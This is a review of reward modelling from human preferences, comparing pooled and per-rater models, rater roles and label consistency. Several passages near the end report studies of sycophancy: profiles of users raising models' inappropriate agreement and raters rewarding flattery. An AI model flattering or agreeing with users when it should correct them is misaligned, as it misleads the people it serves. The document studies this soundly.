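A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei apply this to preferences by giving a network several of one rater's labelled comparisons, followed by a new pair. They analyse a network simplified to a single layer of linear attention. It averages the feature differences in the examples, with signs set by the labels, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the rater's weights.

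They prove that this estimate stays wrong for some new raters, even with unlimited examples. Suppose rhyme is the only feature, and the first poem in every pair scores 1 higher on it. A rater with a weight of 1 on rhyme picks the first poem 73 per cent of the time, so with choices coded as +1 and −1, the average is 0.46. The network can recover the weight by multiplying this average by 2.16. A rater with a weight of 4 picks the first poem 98 per cent of the time and has an average of 0.96. The same multiplier gives this rater a weight of 2.09, so the network predicts that they pick the first poem 89 per cent of the time.

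Sun, Xu and Wei interpret the result as a limit on the information in binary labels, and they propose adding response times. But the labels do contain information about the second rater's weight, since the log-odds of 98.2 per cent are 4. Logistic regression would recover the weights from enough labels if the comparisons varied in every feature. The proof therefore shows that this network can't invert the sigmoid, though a network with more layers might.

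### When raters' differences help

A pooled model treats an unusual rater's tastes as noise, but a per-rater model can use that rater's labels to learn the features. Suppose every rater weights rhyme and originality equally. If the model overestimates a poem's rhyme by 1 and underestimates its originality by 1, the errors cancel in every rater's score, so they can't be detected from the labels. Adding a rater who cares only about rhyme would make the mistake detectable, because the model's score for that rater would be too high.

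Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a condition on user diversity. If g is the error in the shared features and w_u is a user's list of weights, the average squared error in the users' rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_u \cdot g)^2\big]$$

The condition requires this quantity to stay above some positive minimum for every feature error that would change which response the model recommends, even when the estimated weights are nearly correct. The users' weights must therefore together cover every direction in which such an error could occur.

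Kang proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for learning at the fastest rates. If the condition holds, the total regret, or lost reward, of a simple method that always acts on its current estimates stays bounded however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of labels the method needs grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent roughly doubles the number of labels. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with time for every method in a broad class.

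The proof assumes that each user has fixed weights, follows the Bradley-Terry formula (or its extension to longer lists of options) and has a best response that beats the next one by a clear margin. It also assumes a finite set of users who keep returning. An error that changes none of these users' rewards is harmless to them, but it could matter to a new user with different weights. A developer who expects new users therefore needs a more varied group of raters than the theorem requires.

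### Results with real raters

Kang describes the evidence for personalised models as mixed, because some studies find that they outperform pooled models while others find that pooled models match or beat them. When the comparison is with a well-trained pooled model, the result depends heavily on whether the raters are real people.

Lee and colleagues trained several methods on the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and averaged the results over five runs. The figures are the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over raters in the training data and new ones:

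| Data | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 90.4 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| TL;DR, real raters comparing summaries | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM, real raters | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

PAL, another per-rater method, describes each rater as a mixture of prototypes. On the simulated users, VRF beat the pooled model by 4.9 points, but the other per-rater methods did worse than the pooled model. Personalisation can also fail to transfer to new users. A further method, PReF, scored 94.4 per cent on simulated users it had trained on and 81.1 per cent on new ones, while the pooled model scored about 90 per cent on both.

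With real raters, VRF's advantage over pooling falls to about 2 points, and it isn't clear that this advantage comes from information about the rater. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's special loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 per cent, below the pooled model, although it still had the same information about each rater. VRF's lead over PAL, the next-best method on PRISM's new raters, was also largest when each rater had supplied a single label. If the lead came from learning more about individuals, it should be largest when each rater has supplied more labels. VRF may simply be better at avoiding errors when it has little information about a rater.

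The pooled model was also overconfident. Its average log loss on PRISM was 0.686. A model with the same accuracy that always gave its preferred response a 60 per cent chance would have scored 0.673. VRF achieved 0.635. A pooled model with better-calibrated predictions might achieve some of that improvement.

RBD allows a more direct test, because the personal part can be removed after training. Eldagla and colleagues applied it to Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. They selected 200 users with English-language data and at least 50 labelled pairs each. The median was 225 pairs, far more than in PRISM. Skywork, an openly available reward model, predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices without further training, and RBD predicted about 67 per cent. Removing every personal deviation changed the result by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement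 came from the part that all raters share.

The personal part still added nothing when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps deviations small, or when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs. LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of its training labels but only about 61 per cent of held-out ones, which suggests it had memorised the training data.

The researchers then trained the shared part on 140 of the users and tested it on the other 60:

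| Labels from each new rater | Shared part only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Fitting separate weights to each rater never helped, and with 5 or 10 labels the weights seem to have fitted noise. On PRISM, with 1,029 users, a reward function fitted to a rater predicted that rater's choices no better than one fitted to another rater chosen at random.

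LoRe's original paper reported higher accuracy, but Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. The code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. Eldagla and colleagues say private correspondence with LoRe's developers points to the same cause.

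### Why the personal part adds so little

To test whether 15 or so labels per rater are too few, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data to create two groups of users with exactly opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. When they compared fits directly, a user's own reward function was right 88 per cent of the time, and a single function for everyone was right 57 per cent of the time. PRISM's raters therefore probably don't divide into two such groups, though the researchers acknowledge that weaker or more complicated differences could still exist.

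The planted difference was also easy to detect, because the researchers put it directly into the numbers that describe each response. Those numbers come from a reward model trained to predict pooled preferences. If that training discarded details that people disagree about, RBD couldn't recover them, and the control would not reveal the loss. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by training the whole network, but their model is much smaller and its gains on real raters are still modest.

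Accuracy can also miss real differences between raters. Suppose half the raters choose the first goldfish poem 90 per cent of the time and half choose it 60 per cent of the time. Pooled and per-rater models would both predict the first poem for everyone and be right 75 per cent of the time. Only the per-rater model would get each rater's probability right, which would reduce the average log loss from 0.56 to 0.50. The RBD comparison uses accuracy, so it is good evidence that the personal part rarely turns a wrong prediction into a right one, but weaker evidence that raters are alike.

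Finally, raters may be inconsistent. If most people would often change their answer when asked the same question again, even a perfect per-rater model could barely improve on pooling. These tests can't measure this inconsistency because they don't repeat questions.

### When user profiles help

Information about a person can also come from sources other than labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can use a profile drawn from a user's earlier questions. The benchmark has 2,830 user questions, each paired with a list of points that the answer should cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human checkers gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, although the rejected responses, which avoided the points, scored somewhat lower.

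Without a profile, no reward model got more than 75.94 per cent right in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash got 98 to 99 per cent when it had the user's list. Accurate information about what a user wants can therefore make a large difference, but the test is close to circular, because the same list determined which response counted as better. The users didn't choose between the responses, so the benchmark measures whether a model can work out and apply stated requirements rather than whether it can predict a rater's labels.

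Developers usually have to infer such requirements. When Ma and colleagues put users' past questions straight into the prompt, accuracy fell. A separate model trained to turn the history into a list of likely requirements recovered the loss, and often did better than using no profile. They also trained new reward models with and without a summary of each user, on two sizes of Llama. The Bradley-Terry versions scored as follows:

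| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, without profile | 69.01% | 71.15% | 71.01% |
| 3B, with profile | 67.97% | 68.55% | 69.09% |
| 8B, without profile | 59.32% | 57.53% | 60.89% |
| 8B, with profile | 60.71% | 60.26% | 62.41% |

The profile lowered the 3B model's accuracy in all three areas, by 2.6 points in Lifestyle, and raised the 8B model's. Across five methods, profiles helped the 8B model in 12 of 15 cases. But the 8B Bradley-Terry model with profiles was still at least 8 points behind the 3B model without them, so its gains started from a weak baseline. With about 1,000 questions per area, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the consistent direction of the changes is more informative than any single change.

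The labels "with" and "without" are also slightly misleading. According to the paper, the Bradley-Terry model "without" a profile still received some context about the user, and the model "with" one received an additional summary. The fall from 71.15 to 68.55 per cent therefore shows that more information about a user can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that all such information is useless.

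### Rankings for individual users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports much larger differences between people. The researchers ranked up to 20 language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, or almost none, with Bradley-Terry scores, and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts scores a little after each contest.

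Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users, and suggest that Bradley-Terry scores are more sensitive to individual preferences. Noise more likely explains the difference between 0.04 and 0.43, since both figures come from the same votes. Twenty-five votes among 20 models give each model an average of 2.5 contests, and a model that wins or loses all of its contests can get an extreme Bradley-Terry score. Elo limits this effect because it starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote. One could test this explanation by splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two resulting rankings agree more with each other than with the overall ranking.

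Some of the remaining differences may come from what people ask. A programmer and a novelist could rank language models differently even if they would agree about every pair of responses. A pooled reward model can account for this without any information about the rater, because its input includes the prompt.

The researchers also predicted users' rankings from the topics and style of their questions. This reduced the error by 35 per cent for Elo and 12 per cent for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. However, they measured the improvement on the same 18 users they had used to choose the network's design, so the figures are probably too high.

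### Whether one person has one distribution

The population account treats each label as a draw from one fixed distribution for everyone. A per-rater Bradley-Terry model may only apply the same assumption to each person separately, giving each rater their own fixed distribution. Barreto and colleagues explicitly treat the label as a biased coin toss whose probability is fixed given the rater, the prompt and the two responses.

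A rater's preferences can change with context, which a fixed probability hides. Suppose a rater chooses short answers 90 per cent of the time at work and 10 per cent at home, and labels equally often in both places. A per-rater model predicts 50 per cent and gives length no weight, as if the rater didn't care about it. Averaging over one person's contexts can therefore hide strong preferences, just as averaging over different people can.

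Measuring uncertainty about a rater doesn't solve this. In VRF, the two labels that implied values of 2 and −1 gave a combined variance of 0.8, and the variance would have been the same if both had implied 2. It shrinks with every label, however much the labels conflict. The variance measures uncertainty about a rater's tastes on the assumption that they are fixed, so it doesn't measure how much they change.

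The objection is weaker than it first looks, because the reward already depends on the prompt. A rater can want brief answers about code and long ones about history without any change of mind. Developers can also add other circumstances to the model:

$$P(u \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b \text{ in context } c) = \sigma(r_{u,c}(a) - r_{u,c}(b))$$

A rater's weights might also depend on context, such as the device, the time of day or the purpose of the conversation. Fitting separate weights for each combination of rater and context leaves fewer labels for each fit. With 1,000 raters, 8 features and 3 contexts, the model would need 24,000 weights instead of 8,000. A rater with 15 labels would have about 5 per context, and with that few labels, personal weights did worse than pooling on Community Alignment. If each context shifts everyone's weights in the same way, the model needs only 24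 extra numbers, but it can't represent people who react to a context in opposite ways.

A developer can handle gradual change by giving recent labels more weight, but this too reduces the effective amount of data. If a rater gives 10 labels a month and a label's weight halves every month, the total weight never exceeds that of 20 new labels. For moods that nobody records, a developer could group labels by session instead of by person and infer a hidden variable for each session, as VPL does for each rater. The model would then need several labels from a session before it could predict the rest with much accuracy.

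How finely to divide the reward function depends on where the variation lies, which a developer could measure by repeating questions. Suppose two different raters disagree 50 per cent of the time, a rater asked again weeks later changes their answer 40 per cent of the time, and a rater asked again in the same session changes it 15 per cent of the time. Subtracting as before, stable differences between people account for 10 of the 50 points, changes between sessions for 25, and momentary wavering for 15. The last figure would be too low if raters remembered their first answers, so the repeated question would need to be well disguised. With these numbers, a per-rater model would miss most of the predictable variation, and a developer would do better to model the session.

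## What each account takes a preference to be

A pooled model, an implicit preference distribution and a per-rater model could all give the first goldfish poem a 60 per cent chance of winning. All three would use the same formula, but the figure would mean something different in each, and a developer would have different reasons for acting on it.

### Who has the preference

A preference belongs to a group in the population account and to a person in the other two. An implicit preference distribution must add up to a fixed total across all possible responses, but a per-rater model's scores don't have to.

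| | Population account | Implicit preference distribution | Per-rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the preference | A population of raters | One person, over all possible responses | Each person separately |
| What 60 per cent means | How often randomly drawn raters choose the first poem | One person's tendency to choose it | One person's tendency, often mixed with the modeller's ignorance about that person |
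| What disagreement between raters is | A fact about the population | A sign that there is more than one distribution | A difference that the model can represent |

We can tell what a probability means by what would change it. A frequency changes when the population changes, and a tendency changes when the person changes. A probability that expresses the modeller's ignorance changes when the modeller learns something, even if nobody's tastes have changed. In the earlier example with two types of rater, learning two labels raised the predicted chance that the rater would choose a rhyming poem, although the rater's tendency had stayed the same. If a rater's tastes are completely fixed, any probability between 0 and 1 for that rater's choice expresses ignorance.

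None of the accounts determines whether disagreement is error. A developer who accepts the population account could regard the forty raters who chose the second poem as mistaken, report the split as a fact, or build a second model for them. But the choice of account affects which of these options are available. When a pooled score hides the opposite tastes of two coffee drinkers, nobody can preserve or act on their disagreement.

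Raters also compare single responses, whereas a developer has to choose a language model that will write many different ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that no method can infer preferences between models from preferences between responses without making assumptions. Suppose one model writes the better answer 90 per cent of the time and insults the user the other 10 per cent. It wins 90 per cent of comparisons, but a sensible person might still refuse to use it.

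Their remedy is to show raters samples from two models and ask how often they would prefer each model. They tested it on stories by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. It reproduced all five expected results, while averages of ratings from 1 to 5 reproduced two. The expected results rested partly on the assumption that larger models write better stories, so the test measures agreement with that assumption as well as the quality of the method.

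### What raters are for

Whether the forty raters made a mistake depends on what the developer hired them to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to label everything themselves. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision counts because of who they are.

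Suppose the designers think the second poem is better, and 60 of 100 raters choose the first. If the raters' role is extension, those 60 are wrong and the designers can overrule them. If the role is evidence, the designers should become less confident in their view. If the role is authority, the first poem may win even though the designers still disagree.

Coyne finds examples of each in published work. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote in 2022 that it was training the model towards its own preferences as researchers, and it used 75 per cent agreement with its own labels as a soft cut-off for hiring raters. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better, because the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups' predicted votes should count and in what proportion, is an example of the authority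 role. It is an imperfect example, because the developer who picks the jury keeps much of the power.

Raters are hired workers who answer to a company, and Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no authority. But Coyne thinks a random or representative group could have some if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions, much as governments set up independent agencies. Ordinary labelling projects rarely meet those conditions.

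Each role has practical consequences:

| Role | Whom to hire | What agreement between raters is good for | How to pool the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who answer as the designers would | Checking quality, along with the designers' own labels | The majority's choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Checking quality, since they should converge on the same fact | The majority's choice is usually enough |
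| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Describing the community; low agreement is not a fault | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Describing the group; low agreement is not a fault | A voting rule, which needs a moral defence |

The last column affects the scores directly, because a developer who keeps only the majority's choice discards how close the vote was.

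When raters judge questions of fact, losing the percentages may not matter. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, so the raters' knowledge matters more than their number.

Mixing the two roles can defeat the purpose of both. If a developer drops raters for disagreeing with the designers and then presents the remaining labels as the public's view, those labels reflect people who tend to agree with the designers. Coyne warns that the developer can also evade responsibility this way, by appearing to have handed over a decision that it kept.

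Vague instructions cause a related problem. A rater told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's, so some of the disagreement between raters will be about what the task is rather than about the responses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) offers some evidence that the raters' role affects their labels. The paper measures how often the chosen response validated the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it validated the user less. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, this margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's raters took part in a project about diverse values. But the prompts and responses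 also differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role.

The closest of the three roles for per-rater models is evidence about a community's views, where the community is a single person, though the fit is imperfect. Users themselves would then be the right people to hire, since a stranger's labels can teach the model which features of a response matter but not how much a particular user cares about them. Good data would require raters to be consistent with their own earlier answers, but it wouldn't matter whether they agreed with each other.

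### The roles applied to three prompts

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Coyne recommends treating raters' choices as evidence about the correct dose, so the developer should hire raters who know about medicines. If they split 60/40 between two answers that give different doses, at least 40 per cent of them are wrong. The split may show how hard the question is, but it is no reason to give the minority's dose in 40 per cent of replies, or to give it to the users who would prefer it.

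Suppose the developer has to decide whether the reply should sound excited or neutral. There is no correct tone, and Coyne thinks the extension role fits best because a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product speaks. Raters can add evidence about what customers like. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, lists tone among the things clearly appropriate to personalise. The two views are compatible, since a company may be entitled to set one tone for everyone and still serve its users better by letting them choose.

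A request for a plan for a five-day fast is harder because it raises several questions. The danger of the fast is a medical question, so the developer needs evidence from experts. People who have had eating disorders may also notice dangers that others miss. Coyne argues that a varied group is more useful than a proportional one for finding such harms.

Reasonable people who agree on the medicine may still disagree about how much risk a chatbot should help an adult to take. Coyne considers both extension and authority defensible in such cases, but democratic legitimacy favours authority when the decision affects many people.

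A single label for the better reply would combine the medical judgement with the moral one. A 60/40 split could then mean that raters disagree about the danger, about personal freedom, or about both. Coyne recommends labelling each quality separately, using raters suited to judging it. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision requires choosing between the same three roles.

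### Whether a label measures a standing attitude

Each role assumes that raters have a judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't, and set out three conditions under which a label measures a standing attitude:

- **A well-defined question.** Raters understand what they are judging in the same way. The condition fails if "helpful" means informative to one rater and comforting to another.
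- **A stable attitude.** Raters already have a view, and it persists over time and in different contexts.
- **Valid elicitation.** The labelling task captures that view without distorting it.

These three conditions show that a label measures something about the rater, but not that raters share a common value. One rater who has always liked rhyme and another who has always disliked it could meet all three conditions and still disagree about every pair of poems. The conditions therefore don't justify Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that disagreement is then mainly random error.

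The argument draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion for the question to measure. The argument also draws on later work by Paul Slovic and others, who found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when an outcome is described as 90 per cent survival rather than 10 per cent mortality.

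A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who wavers, choosing A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating raters the same way when they have no preference at all, or when their choice depends on wording or order that the model shouldn't learn from.

A Bradley-Terry model tolerates some labels that don't reflect a preference. If 80 per cent of considered labels favour A, the score gap is 1.39. If 30 per cent of all labels are random, A's share falls to 71 per cent and the gap to 0.90, but A still ranks first. Labels that don't reflect a preference do more harm if they lean one way, towards longer responses for instance, because collecting more labels would then reinforce the error.

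Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, there were 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 20 per cent of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then classified 44 cases, selected because the ratings differed even though the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement failures and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. Because of how the cases were selected, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about, say, a greeting.

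Some of these differences may arise because PRISM's raters often scored up to four responses side by side. A rater might give a plain greeting 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to a better one, yet always rank the same replies in the same order. Pairwise labels depend only on that order, so inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent labels.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent in meaning, but 17 per cent of the time a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one description of overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

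When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. The abstract describes the 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the results section gives them as the gap between the two groups. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

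The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Filtering also removes lenient raters more often than severe ones. This could be justified if raters are evidence about a fact and inconsistency is a sign of carelessness. But if raters have authority as representatives, filtering changes who is represented. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

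People's general views may be steadier than their particular choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's raters after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47 per cent chose to edit what they had written.

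The same people also ranked and rated four conversations in one sitting. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Asking in a different way changed many people's favourite, although ties in the ratings may account for some of the changes.

### From disagreement to personalisation

Disagreement between raters is often the starting point of an argument for personalised models. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

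1. Raters choose differently when they compare the same responses.
2. Some of these differences last, because people differ stably from one another.
3. The lasting differences concern matters on which no single answer is right for everyone.
4. A developer can learn what each person wants well enough to serve them better than a pooled model would.
5. Giving people what they would choose benefits them or respects their autonomy.
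6. Nobody has a stronger claim against doing so, such as a claim to safety, privacy or equal treatment.

If all six hold, the developer should personalise the model on the matters in question, but not necessarily on others.

The claims that raters differ, that the differences last and that a developer can learn them are empirical. Existing data clearly supports the first. Testing the second requires repeated labels from the same raters, because anonymous labels fit all three cases described earlier, in which raters waver, have fixed preferences or are indifferent. Labels can't settle whether a question has a single right answer, since a group can unanimously agree on the wrong dose. The last two premises are moral, but they also depend on what happens to people who use personalised models.

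Kirk and colleagues tested how well a developer can learn people's preferences. Using PRISM, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's labels with ordinary DPO, and another with a version of DPO that learns a short code for each rater. The returning raters then talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained models, the original model, and a model with a written description of the rater in its prompt.

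On a 100-point scale, raters scored the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personalised model 5.8 points above the original. About three quarters of the personalised model's improvement therefore required no information about the individual. After full conversations, the pooled and personalised models did not differ significantly in their chances of being ranked first. The written description lowered scores by 3.6 points, largely because it made answers shorter. Personalisation seems to have helped a little on average, and people with unusual tastes may have gained more.

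The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people benefit from getting what they choose. With response length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement) on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. If people reward flattery in the moment but would reject it on reflection, the labels record only the first preference, and the developer has to decide which one to serve.

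### The case for personalising

Gârbacea mainly argues that pooling labels repeatedly overrides minority preferences. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct. The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose people split 60/40 on directness, formality and length, and their tastes on the three are unrelated. A model that follows the majority on each matches all three preferences for only 22 per cent of people and none for 6 per cent.

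Many of these differences are legitimate. For example, an expert may want formal notation where a beginner wants an analogy. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This would be true if the developer knew everyone's tastes. With little data, however, personal weights can make predictions worse, as they did in Eldagla and colleagues' tests.

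A strong reply is that people can ask for what they want. A pooled model can write free verse for anyone who requests it, without inferring who would like it. Gârbacea answers that users shouldn't have to keep engineering prompts to get suitable behaviour, but saved settings would avoid most of that work and leave users in control. Raters in Kirk and colleagues' study also favoured active methods, such as stating their preferences. On average, they rated the acceptability of these methods at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics and similar information.

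Asking works less well when people don't know what to ask for. In the student-aid case, a student who has never heard of the grant can't ask about it. A personalised model could mention it unprompted, but only if it had the family's income or inferred it. Gârbacea counts such inferences among the privacy risks of personalisation. Mentioning the grant to everyone would help the same students without profiling anyone, though it would slightly inconvenience the rest.

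### The case for pooling

If everyone uses the same model, an auditor can test it once, and people can hold the developer to a common standard. A model that behaves differently for each user is harder to check. Gârbacea replies that tone, format and level of detail can vary freely between users, but value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety must stay the same for everyone.

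This works well for tone, but Gârbacea also treats emphasis as suitable for personalisation, and there the boundary is hard to draw. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an answer about the philosopher J. L. Austin for a user who preferred logical positivism to Austin's school. The answer stressed the weaknesses a logical positivist would see in his work. Every statement in such an answer could be accurate, yet the user would get a one-sided picture.

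Pooling may also reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they should have corrected or challenged the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, while someone else's profile made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than without a profile.

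The users in that test were artificial, so the figures don't show how often flattery occurs in normal use. The figures also concern profiles in a prompt, and a reward model that has learned that someone likes short answers may not have the same effect.

Pooling doesn't remove flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chosen responses were more agreeable than rejected ones by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so the labels only weakly favour flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the two fine-tuned models together scored half a point higher for sycophancy on the ten-point scale than the models without that training, but that comparison doesn't separate the pooled model from the personalised one.

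Much of a model's sycophancy may come from training that precedes preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three open models and found it well established after they had learned from general text and example answers. Preference training often changed it little. If that holds more widely, neither pooling nor separating raters' labels will reduce sycophancy much.

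Personalisation may also contribute less to users' attachment to chatbots than some people fear. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and five days is too short to rule out slower effects.

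Fairness is another reason for pooling, since every rater's view counts towards one model for everybody. One objection is that an equal vote does little for people who always lose. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when there are many votes, because people who lose one may win another.

Whether this happens is an empirical question. Suppose ten questions of taste each split 60/40. About one person in 10,000 loses every vote if people's tastes on the ten questions are unrelated, but 4,000 in 10,000 do if the same people are in the minority each time. A developer needs labels grouped by rater to tell which case applies, and so whether pooling is fair in this sense.

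If the same group keeps losing, giving its labels enough extra weight to win would only change who loses. When groups disagree about tone, the developer can end the conflict by giving each group the tone it wants. That doesn't work for the five-day fast, because some raters think a chatbot shouldn't help anyone with it, and refusing only those raters would still go against their view.
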